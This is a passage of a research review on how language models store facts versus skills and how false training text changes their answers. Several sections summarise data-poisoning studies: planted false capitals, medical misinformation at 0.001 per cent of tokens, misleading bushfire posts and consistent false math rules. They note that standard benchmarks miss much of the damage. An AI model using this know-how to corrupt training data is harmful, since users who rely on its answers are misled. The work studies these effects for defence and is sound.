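Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested the method itself in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small GPT-2-type models, removed the text that should have taught a particular fact or point of grammar, and retrained. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they deleted every sentence that named both places. For less common names, they also deleted sentences that named only one of the pair.

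The deletions had a surprisingly small effect on facts. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5 per cent of the relevant facts right before the deletions and 17.3 per cent after. It lost 261 facts but gained some, because deleting "Warsaw" removed a wrong answer that had been competing with "Prague" on a question about the Czech Republic. The filter probably missed some ways of naming things, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones.

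Grammar depended more on particular sentences. One test concerned words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negative or a question around them. The largest model chose the grammatical sentence 86 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent (guessing would give 50) after the researchers removed examples of correct use. So it is not always true that a fact depends on a few texts and a pattern on text in general.

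The researchers then tested whether influence functions could find the deleted sentences for the facts the model had lost. At best, 26 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences from Wikipedia named both halves of the fact, compared with 35 per cent from a different corpus. With one version of the method, 66 per cent named only one half, such as Paris but not France.

This weakens part of the argument from the Command R models. If the method often misses sentences that state a fact, an answer's absence from a list of 500 passages is poor evidence that the answer was unimportant. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is less affected, since the same method produced both results. Sindlinger and colleagues tested no reasoning tasks, and their models were far smaller. But their result complicates plans to fact-check only part of a corpus, because text that never states a fact may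 still affect whether the model gets it right.

### Removing weights from a trained model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the separation in the weights. They measured loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, and averaged it over about 20 million tokens. A direction here is a set of weights changing together in fixed proportions. Average curvature is high when a direction affects predictions on many texts, because moving the weights along it makes all those predictions worse. If the direction matters to only a few texts, its effect nearly disappears in the average, so the loss looks almost flat.

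They removed the flattest directions from MLP weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, choosing the settings that best stopped the model from reciting memorised text. Then they tested it on other tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
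| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The trivia benchmark TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers tested it both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Accuracy from memory fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent, but with the page it fell only from 76.0 to 72.0. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. On matching companies to their chief executives, it dropped by 78 per cent of its original value, while on some very common kinds of fact it hardly changed.

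Mathematics doesn't fit a simple division into facts and skills, because editing the model reduced its mathematical performance more than its factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and reached the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Simple arithmetic results, such as seven times eight, may be stored much as the names of capital cities are, or arithmetic may need precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

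The result for logic is less secure than it looks in the table. The edited model improved at evaluating true-or-false expressions, from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, which is hard to dismiss. But on some other logic puzzles the original model was already close to guessing, so its score could not fall much. On a puzzle about which of three people ends up with an object after several swaps, it scored 34.8 per cent before the edit. The edit also did not change attention, so logical reasoning may have survived partly because it happens there.

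Other work looks for a "reasoning direction" in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether such a direction survives further training, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions with Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction separated the two groups perfectly both before and after reinforcement learning, but the direction changed. The average cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.45, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. A developer who finds a reasoning direction therefore can't assume that it will stay the same after further training. The result is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the vocabulary of the questions alone separated the groups almost as well. The direction may only distinguish prompts that sound like mathematics from prompts that sound like trivia.

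### Models that keep facts in an outside store

Developers can design a model to separate facts from skills instead of looking for a boundary between them in a finished model. Karpathy's "cognitive core" would look up most facts, and several groups have trained small models along these lines.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, introduced what later work calls limited-memory language models. They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to mark the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value (such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). In the training text, a database query comes before each value, and the loss excludes the value. The model therefore learns when to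 query the database and how to continue from the returned value, but is not trained to memorise that value.

In the false sentence about the capital of France, the loss would skip "Berlin". The database would still contain "Berlin", and the model would repeat it, but someone could correct the mistake by changing one entry.

The researchers compared models trained on the same text with and without the database. In biographies written by models with 382 million weights, the database raised the share of supported claims from 14.0 to 31.9 per cent, close to the 34.0 per cent of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Scores on five tests of language understanding stayed about the same. Deleting entries also stopped the model from reproducing selected facts, without retraining. The method only handles facts that fit the form of an entity, a relation and a value. Zhao and colleagues say it does not currently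 cover long explanations or questions that combine several facts.

A successor from the same university, Cornell, relaxes the format. In Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, the store holds free-form phrases, and the model searches it with its own internal activations instead of a written query. These are the scores of models with 360 million weights, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text:

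| Test | Ordinary model | With store | Same model, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Biographies, supported claims | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Language understanding was again similar to the ordinary model's. The last column shows that most, but not all, of the factual knowledge had moved out of the weights. On one set of questions about obscure subjects, most remaining errors came from fetching the wrong phrase. The model also failed to look things up when it should have, and forcing it to search before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

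Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a more drastic design in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. To remove facts about named things, they replaced names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin" then become the same sentence, so it makes no difference which one the corpus contained. Dates and numbers stayed in, and the software missed 10 to 13 per cent of names.

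The resulting models answered factual questions from memory at close to chance, as intended. When given a text to read, they did better than ordinary models trained on the same corpus. Among models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, they scored 95.1 on checking claims against evidence, compared with 86.0 for the ordinary model, and answered 56.7 per cent of reading-comprehension questions correctly, compared with 49.8 per cent. One reason may be that a model with no memory of a person has nothing that could conflict with the passage it is reading. These models needed fine-tuning for each task, and the largest had only 3 billion weights.

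Together these designs are better evidence for the structure view than anything found in the weights of ordinary models. Small models can learn to read and write without memorising who was born where. But the outside store has to be accurate, so developers still have to check the facts in it. Nobody in these experiments deliberately put false values in the training text. Doing so, and then attaching a correct store, would test fairly directly whether a developer could ignore such errors.

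### Tasks that need both

Even a perfect database of facts would not be enough if reasoning depends on having facts in memory, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. The paper reports that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons before answering a factual question, it often lists related facts. Giving the model only those facts, with reasoning switched off, still helped it retrieve the answer. Recalling one fact apparently makes another easier to recall, and a model that had to query a database for each fact would need a way to determine what to look up.

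Better memory can also improve reasoning. DeepSeek built a model with 27 billion weights, some of them in a large table used to look up short, common word sequences such as names and stock phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a model that had no table but was the same size and used the same amount of computation. The table raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.4 points, and raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, by more, 5.0 points. The paper's analysis suggests that an ordinary model uses its early layers to piece together familiar phrases, and that the table frees those layers for harder work. The table is part of the model and learns from the same text as the rest, so this result doesn't justify leaving errors in that text. Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025)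 uses a related design, in which a small core model fetches extra weights for rare knowledge. A core of 160 million weights with 18 million fetched ones performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size.

Science questions show the mixture most clearly. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, a different group from the one that tested Qwen's memory of MATH-500, compared factual and procedural hints. For each problem, GPT-5.2 wrote one short paragraph of relevant definitions and formulas, and another on how to approach that type of problem. Neither was allowed to give the answer. Six models then tried the problems with one hint or the other. Averaged over the six, the gains in percentage points were:

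| Problems | Factual hint | Procedural hint |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 14.1 | 15.5 |

Factual hints helped far more on GPQA than on the other two benchmarks, and four of the six models gained most from them there. Yet procedural hints were slightly better even on GPQA. Wu and colleagues describe procedural hints as consistently more helpful, which slightly overstates the result, since factual hints did better in 4 of the 18 comparisons. The two kinds of hint also overlap. Advice to apply conservation of energy, for example, gives the model a way to proceed and also identifies the relevant law.

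The models received these hints while answering, so the experiment shows what they lacked but not what their training text should contain. Still, the result makes it hard to treat science as a skill that a model could learn from text with unreliable facts. A student who sets up a chemistry problem correctly but misremembers the formula still gets the wrong answer, and a model that looks up the formula must first recognise which one it needs.

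## How a model takes in facts, and what false ones do

A model has to learn formulas and dates from training text unless it looks them up. It learns true and false ones by the same process, gradually and with a good deal of forgetting.

### Small gains and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed this process step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining on partly trained OLMo models with one and seven billion weights, and inserted passages about things that do not exist, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. GPT-4 had invented the contents, so the models could not have seen them before. After each training step, the researchers measured the probability that the models gave to key phrases in 1,800 test sentences. Some copied a passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and others combined information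 from several parts of it.

Each passage appeared either once or ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability of the right phrase jumped soon after each appearance and then fell while the model trained on other text. It did not fall all the way back, so repeated appearances added up. If R is the share of a gain that survives t steps later, the forgetting roughly followed

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log(t₂/t₁).

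The model therefore lost about as much between the 10th and the 100th step as between the 100th and the 1,000th. The constant a measures how fast it forgot. In one test with the larger model, a was 0.25 when every appearance used the same words and 0.21 when each was a new paraphrase. Identical copies produced bigger jumps, but the model forgot them faster, so both methods ended at a similar level. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals. This fits the result from *Facts in Stats* that a model needs variety to learn a fact rather than a particular sentence.

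If a fact appears too rarely, the model forgets everything it gained from one appearance before the next. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between appearances that still allows learning. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curves and did not observe a model failing to learn a fact for this reason, so the threshold is a hypothesis. It would explain why one mistaken web page usually does little harm while a popular misconception does a lot.

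The larger model gained more from each appearance, but extra pretraining made little difference. A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned the new passages about as readily as it had after 170 billion. However, the Martian passages did not contradict anything the models had already learned. For a model to learn a false capital of France, the false answer has to become more probable than "Paris", which the model has seen many thousands of times.

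### The stages of learning a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, none of which could be inferred from the others. They tested the models on each person with sentence templates not used for that person in training, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help.

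Very early in training, the models learned how common each value was, for example how often each city appeared as a birthplace. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without knowing anything about any individual. They learned who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau was longer when there were more people to learn about. According to the researchers' fitted curve, ten times as many people made it about six and a half times as long.

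During the plateau, the models were learning which words to use for recall. To predict a birthplace, the attention layers have to carry information about the person's name to the position just before the city. Until they do, an error in predicting the city mostly adjusts weights that have nothing to do with the name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. A model therefore has to learn a general skill before it can recall facts, and these models learned it from text that contained no true facts about real people.

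As soon as the models began to recall facts about the people in their training text, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. Their confidence was lower for these new people, but still far too high. This made it hard to add new people by fine-tuning. Within a few hundred steps, the models had lost much of their knowledge of the original people and had learned little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented the loss. The new biographies did not contradict the old ones, so the damage came from adding unfamiliar facts rather than from falsehood.

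### Why accurate text still leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a pretrained model should be expected to make some factual errors even if every statement in its training text is true. Their main example is birthdays, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

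Suppose a corpus contains many statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears often, while others appear once, perhaps in an obituary. More text of the same kind would include birthdays of people the corpus never mentions. To estimate what share of the new statements would be about these people, a method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of existing statements about people who appear exactly once. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for the unmentioned people about as often as the text does. Since it has no information about them, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time.

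Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of statements whose subject appears in no other statement, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence differs from the frequencies in the text. It is normally small after pretraining, because if it were large, the training algorithm could still lower the loss.

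With s at 20 per cent, 100 million statements and δ at zero, the lower limit is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent. For very large N it approaches 20 per cent, which matches Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, we should expect at least 20 per cent of birthday answers to be wrong. With only a million statements, the lower limit is just 8 per cent, so the rule needs a lot of text. It also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the text.

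The theorem covers arbitrary facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the limit, finds no statistical reason of this kind for errors in arithmetic or errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. Models still make both kinds of error, so those errors must have other causes.

A model can also avoid the limit by admitting ignorance. One that answered from a fixed database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, though it would imitate ordinary text poorly. After pretraining, developers can train a model to decline questions it can't answer, but they have little incentive to do so. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores higher on those nine by guessing.

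This is a serious problem for the accuracy view if it means that correct data will produce correct answers. Removing every false birthday from a corpus would not add mentions of the true ones that rarely appear in it. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the error rate further, but they give no formula for how much.

### How much false text it takes

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 facts. For each fact they wrote a true and a plausible false version, such as that hockey players hit a puck or a ball. They presented both in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts, and varied the share of false versions:

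| Share of false versions in the added text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The ranges cover models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. When true and false versions were equally common, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, probably because they had already learned most of the right answers. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55 per cent for false shares of 50 per cent or more, which does not match these results.) The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent throughout, so the false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

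An individual answer often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly. When the models saw only false versions, their answers shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps. This is compatible with the gradual gains that Chang and colleagues found, since the probability of "ball" can rise steadily for a long time before it passes that of "puck". A developer who checks only the answers may therefore see no sign of trouble until late. The models also gave fewer right answers than before when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, but their errors were more often unclear answers than the specific falsehood from the English text.

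Medical misinformation affected models when it made up a far smaller share of the training text. Alber and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on The Pile, a large public collection of text, and replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training tokens with false medical articles. They prompted the models with phrases such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the generated passages by hand for harmful content. The models produced more misinformation about the targeted subjects and, TechSpot reports, more harmful content about other medical subjects.

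The researchers then tested a smaller share of false text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding for vaccines, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". TechSpot reports that at the same share, over 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information. The increase is more informative, because a small model gets some medical questions wrong whatever its training text contains.

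A share of 0.001 per cent amounted to 2,000 articles on one subject. The larger models in the study, with four billion weights, trained for 100,000 steps on 104.7 billion tokens. Spread evenly over that run, 2,000 articles would come up about once every 50 steps, twice as often as the Martian passages that OLMo learned. A claim's effect probably depends on how often it recurs and how much true text there is about the same subject, rather than on its share of the training text. In The Pile, specific medication names were among the rarest of the medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted, so there would be less true text to counter false claims about them than false claims about blood pressure, for example.

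These studies all repeated chosen falsehoods, which is the worst case, since unrelated mistakes have less chance to accumulate.

### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu found that false facts affected a model's decisions less than they affected its direct answers. They measured the difference with a game called Guess the Capital, after further training eight models on sentences about capitals. For each of 11 target countries, one version of the text added 1,000 sentences with a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and a matched version added 1,000 true ones. In the runs with the two smallest models, both versions also contained 465 true sentences about each target country, and the false sentences made up about 35 per cent of the tokens in the false version, which is an extremely large share.

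In the game, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model does not see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. Exactly four of the questions include either Paris or Berlin but not both. Berlin is normally picked only if at least three of those four answers favour it, so one stray answer cannot change the choice.

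For the direct test, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital and checked whether it rated the false city above the true one. These are the results in per cent:

| Model | Direct: false city preferred | Game: false city chosen, after true text | Game: false city chosen, after false text | Game: correct, after true text | Game: correct, after false text |
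|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

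The false text raised the share of false direct answers to between 95.8 and 100 per cent, but it raised the share of false choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. In the six models tested with four times as many false sentences (4,000), false choices stayed below 20 per cent.

The game's tolerance for one wrong answer explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models trained on true text. The wording of the training sentences may explain more of the gap. In the Qwen2.5 runs described in most detail, the sentences came from only five templates, and the direct test used similar wording. The models may largely have learned to finish such sentences, while still relying on older knowledge for the less familiar questions about groups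 of cities. If so, varied false documents would probably affect decisions more than these sentences did.

The false text did some harm even when a model passed the direct test. With 500 false sentences per country, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true city to the false one. The false text had reduced that model's preference for the true capital in those cases from 18.4 nats per token to just 0.15.

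Many of the new mistakes in the game were not the planted ones. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can end up picking Madrid. Counting only "Berlin" answers would therefore underestimate the damage.

Written reasoning reduced errors about syllogisms, but asking for intermediate steps could also bring back a planted false fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the currency used in a country's capital, either on its own or after naming the capital. One model answered "Euro" for France when asked only for the currency, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then "Pound Sterling". Across 231 questions to three models trained on false capitals, the answer matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it didn't.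 Few of these questions met the researchers' strictest checks, so the frequencies are rough. The difference seems to arise because a model can recall that France uses the euro without recalling a city, whereas writing down the capital first makes it use the false one.

### Correcting the fact afterwards

Further training on unrelated true text did not remove the false capitals. In one experiment, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

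Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, but not always the decisions. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tian and Rizoiu replaced all the true statements about the target countries with false ones, then trained the model on the true ones. The model went back to preferring the true capital in 96 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. But its accuracy in the game fell from between 81 and 94 per cent before the correction to an average of 10.8 per cent, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never trained on false capitals but received the same correction scored 88.4 per cent.

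The corrected model rarely chose the false capital, but it had mostly stopped giving useful answers to questions about groups of cities, even when the true and false capitals were in the same group and either one led to the same answer. The correction had damaged a skill that the false text alone had left mostly intact, and it did so only in models previously trained on false text.

This is the most worrying result in the study, but it may not generalize. When the original training data included true statements alongside the false ones, correction reduced game accuracy only from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. This milder case is more realistic for a well-known fact, because real text about France would also contain plenty of true statements. Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy after correction whether or not they had trained on false capitals, so those runs could not isolate the effect of the falsehoods.

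### The bushfire posts

The Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires misreported legal action against 183 people as arrests for arson. The legal action included cautions, and only 24 people were charged with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu used the posts for a more natural test, with a smaller amount of false text. They further trained a small Qwen model on data that included 100 short passages from the posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of the tokens. Other runs used corrected versions of the posts or neutral text.

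They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. Counts varied across the three runs on the false posts (2, 5 and 8 out of 12), but no corrected or neutral run produced more than 1.

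Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. Each row in the table is based on 12 answers:

| Number in the text | Wording in the text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged fires | 0 | 0 |
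| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charges over alleged fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the story from the wording, more or less independently of the number, which they learned from the figure given. Correcting 183 to 24 and leaving the rest of the text alone would have prevented hardly any of the false claims about arrests.

Replies that gave 183 as the number of people charged also became less common during training, as one would expect from the forgetting curves, falling from 22 out of 48 at an early checkpoint to 3 at the end. But most of those early replies changed to 133, which was still far too high. When the researchers turned the replies into decisions using fixed thresholds of 50 and 100, wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts did not cause all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions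 and those trained on corrected posts made 48.

Accurate text did not reliably teach the right number either. After training on the corrected posts, half of the 36 longer answers gave a wrong count of people charged, such as 14, and none of the models gave the correct count, 24, when asked directly at the end. They had learned that a report on the fires includes a number of people charged, but not which number. The false story was easier to remove from an answer than from the weights. When the prompt supplied the correct legal categories, none of 12 answers from the models trained on false posts said that people had been arrested for arson.

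### Effects on general ability

Standard tests missed most of this damage. Alber and colleagues tested their poisoned medical models on predicting the last word of a story, choosing the likely continuation of everyday scenes, and answering questions from medical exams and research abstracts. Such tests cover thousands of subjects, so false claims about a few have little effect on the total score. A model with only 1.3 billion weights probably also guesses at many of the medical exam questions, which would make a loss of knowledge even harder to see.

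Tian and Rizoiu checked for wider harm with MMLU, the broad knowledge test, which has 14,042 questions. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on text that gave Spain's capital as either Madrid or Beijing. In a separate experiment, the text put the spleen on either its true side of the body, the left, or the right. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Experiment | Before training | After true text | After false text |
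|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.35 | 73.28 | 72.97 |
| Capital of Spain, five worked examples in the prompt | 72.07 | 73.24 | 72.08 |
| Position of the spleen | 77.35 | 69.56 | 69.35 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, training on the false capital, "Beijing", lowered the score by more than four points, but training on the true one, "Madrid", lowered it by almost as much. The 0.31-point difference could easily be chance. Almost all of the loss therefore came from repetitive training, which a comparison with only the original model would not have shown. With worked examples, the difference was 1.16 points, too large to be explained by the choice of questions, so the false capital may have a small general effect. But each row compares only one pair of training runs. In another pair, the model trained on the true capital happened to do so badly that it scored over ten points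 below the one trained on the false capital.

The spleen experiment also shows that a general test can reveal little about a model's knowledge of a particular fact. The false text reversed the model's preference in all 12 targeted test sentences about where the spleen is. But the model still correctly answered the only two MMLU questions that ask for the spleen's location. The model also still knew what the spleen does, since both versions of the text had described that correctly.

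Churina and colleagues found more extensive damage. Their models did much worse on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, after training on false versions of the 52 facts, while models trained on true versions declined only modestly. Scores for truthfulness and for following human preferences mostly held steady. Models with seven billion weights even improved on a formal logic test. There is no obvious reason why learning a false atomic number would improve a model's logic, so something else about these training runs may have affected the scores.

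At first, the models could also produce clear English explanations for their false answers, such as that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Very repetitive true text can have the same effect, so falsehood may not be the cause. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a Llama model trained on true capitals responded to all 768 prompts in a decision task by repeating one passage from its training text.

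On this evidence, false text reliably harms a model's knowledge of the facts it repeatedly misstates. It also harms decisions that depend on those facts, though less severely and less predictably. Its effect on grammar, fluency and general knowledge is not reliably worse than that of equally repetitive true text. The HellaSwag result is the main reason for doubt, and it comes from models trained on almost nothing but those 52 facts.

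## Which errors cancel out and which are learned

The researchers who planted false capitals and false medical claims chose one false version of each fact and repeated it. By contrast, people who misremember a date write many different wrong dates, so a model trained on text containing them often still gives the right one.

### Why the most common answer is often true

Suppose a thousand pages answer the same question. Half are right, and the other half are divided equally among ten different errors. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. If it always writes its most probable answer, it will be right every time, although nothing in this process favors true answers. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it will be wrong half the time.

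The true answer can come out on top even when few pages give it. If a share c of the pages is right and the rest is divided equally among N errors, the truth is the most probable answer when

c > (1 − c)/N, or c > 1/(N + 1).

With ten errors, a share above 9.1 per cent is enough for the correct answer. If all the wrong pages make the same mistake, N is 1 and the correct answer needs a majority.

The same arithmetic can mislead researchers. To find out whether a model prefers the truth, they usually compare the probability of the right answer with that of a single wrong one. In this example the right answer would win by ten to one, which looks like a strong preference. Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

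share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … ).

For the model that copies frequencies, this share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. A share of 50 per cent therefore means no preference, however many forms the errors take.

### Random errors and one false rule

Krestnikov used a program to write 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as a last step that gave 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule. For multiplying out brackets, the rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

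Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on each version and measured the correct solution's share of the probability. For random errors, the calculation included every wrong solution the program could have written, an average of twelve per problem. The false rule allows only one wrong solution, so the probability of a wrong solution cannot be split among several.

| Model size (weights) | Random errors, all possible ones counted | Random errors, only the one in the text counted | One false rule |
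|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model preferred correct solutions to random errors, and by just nine points. Counting a single error would have made that preference look three times as large and made the smaller models appear to share it.

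The small models' figures were low because they had learned the mathematics poorly and gave probability to wrong solutions they had never seen, not because they preferred falsehood. In a related test, the smallest model gave correct answers only 64.1 per cent of the probability even after training on text with no errors. On another set of problems, where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, the preference for correct solutions appeared in models with at least 12 million weights and reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million. The size of the effect is therefore fairly well established, but the model size at which it begins remains uncertain.

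No model preferred the correct solution to the one that followed the false rule. The figures are slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model's figure was 49.3 per cent.

Random errors and the false rule also had different effects when they outnumbered the correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct one a share of 36.1 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent it would get from a model that copied frequencies. But when 80 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model rated the false solution above the correct one in 90 per cent of comparisons.

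The difference also appeared in the models' answers to new problems. When half of the training solutions were wrong, the largest model solved 52.8 per cent of new problems if the errors were random and 35.5 per cent if they followed the false rule. Some of this gap probably arises because random errors split probability among many wrong answers, which is not evidence that the model prefers correct ones, but a user would still benefit from the higher accuracy.

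Krestnikov found that models also fail to resist consistent errors in ordinary prose. A program replaced names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on the mixture rated the true version of a new paragraph above the altered one 46 to 49 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

### Compression and predictability

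Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. If training favours whatever takes the least space to store, a model should learn correct solutions more readily than random errors, which it has to memorise one by one, or a longer false rule. It should be equally likely to learn a false rule of similar length.

The first version of the paper supported this with an experiment that chose at random among several false rules for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the smallest model rated the correct solution above the wrong one 79 per cent of the time, up from 47 per cent. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this result as evidence for compression. Measured against all possible errors, the correct solution's share went from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, so the increase came entirely from dividing the wrong answers between two rules.

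A second experiment varied the length of a single false rule, which added an amount from a stored table to the first multiplication in a problem. When the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct solution's share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent in the largest model, although the longer table should have helped it. Compression therefore remains the motivation for the work, but no experiment has shown that it is the mechanism.

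The rule with a one-entry table is also the exception to the finding that models learn consistent errors as readily as correct answers. It makes every first product wrong by the same amount, yet the correct solution kept an advantage at every model size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but part of the reason may be that the rule left the rest of each derivation correct.

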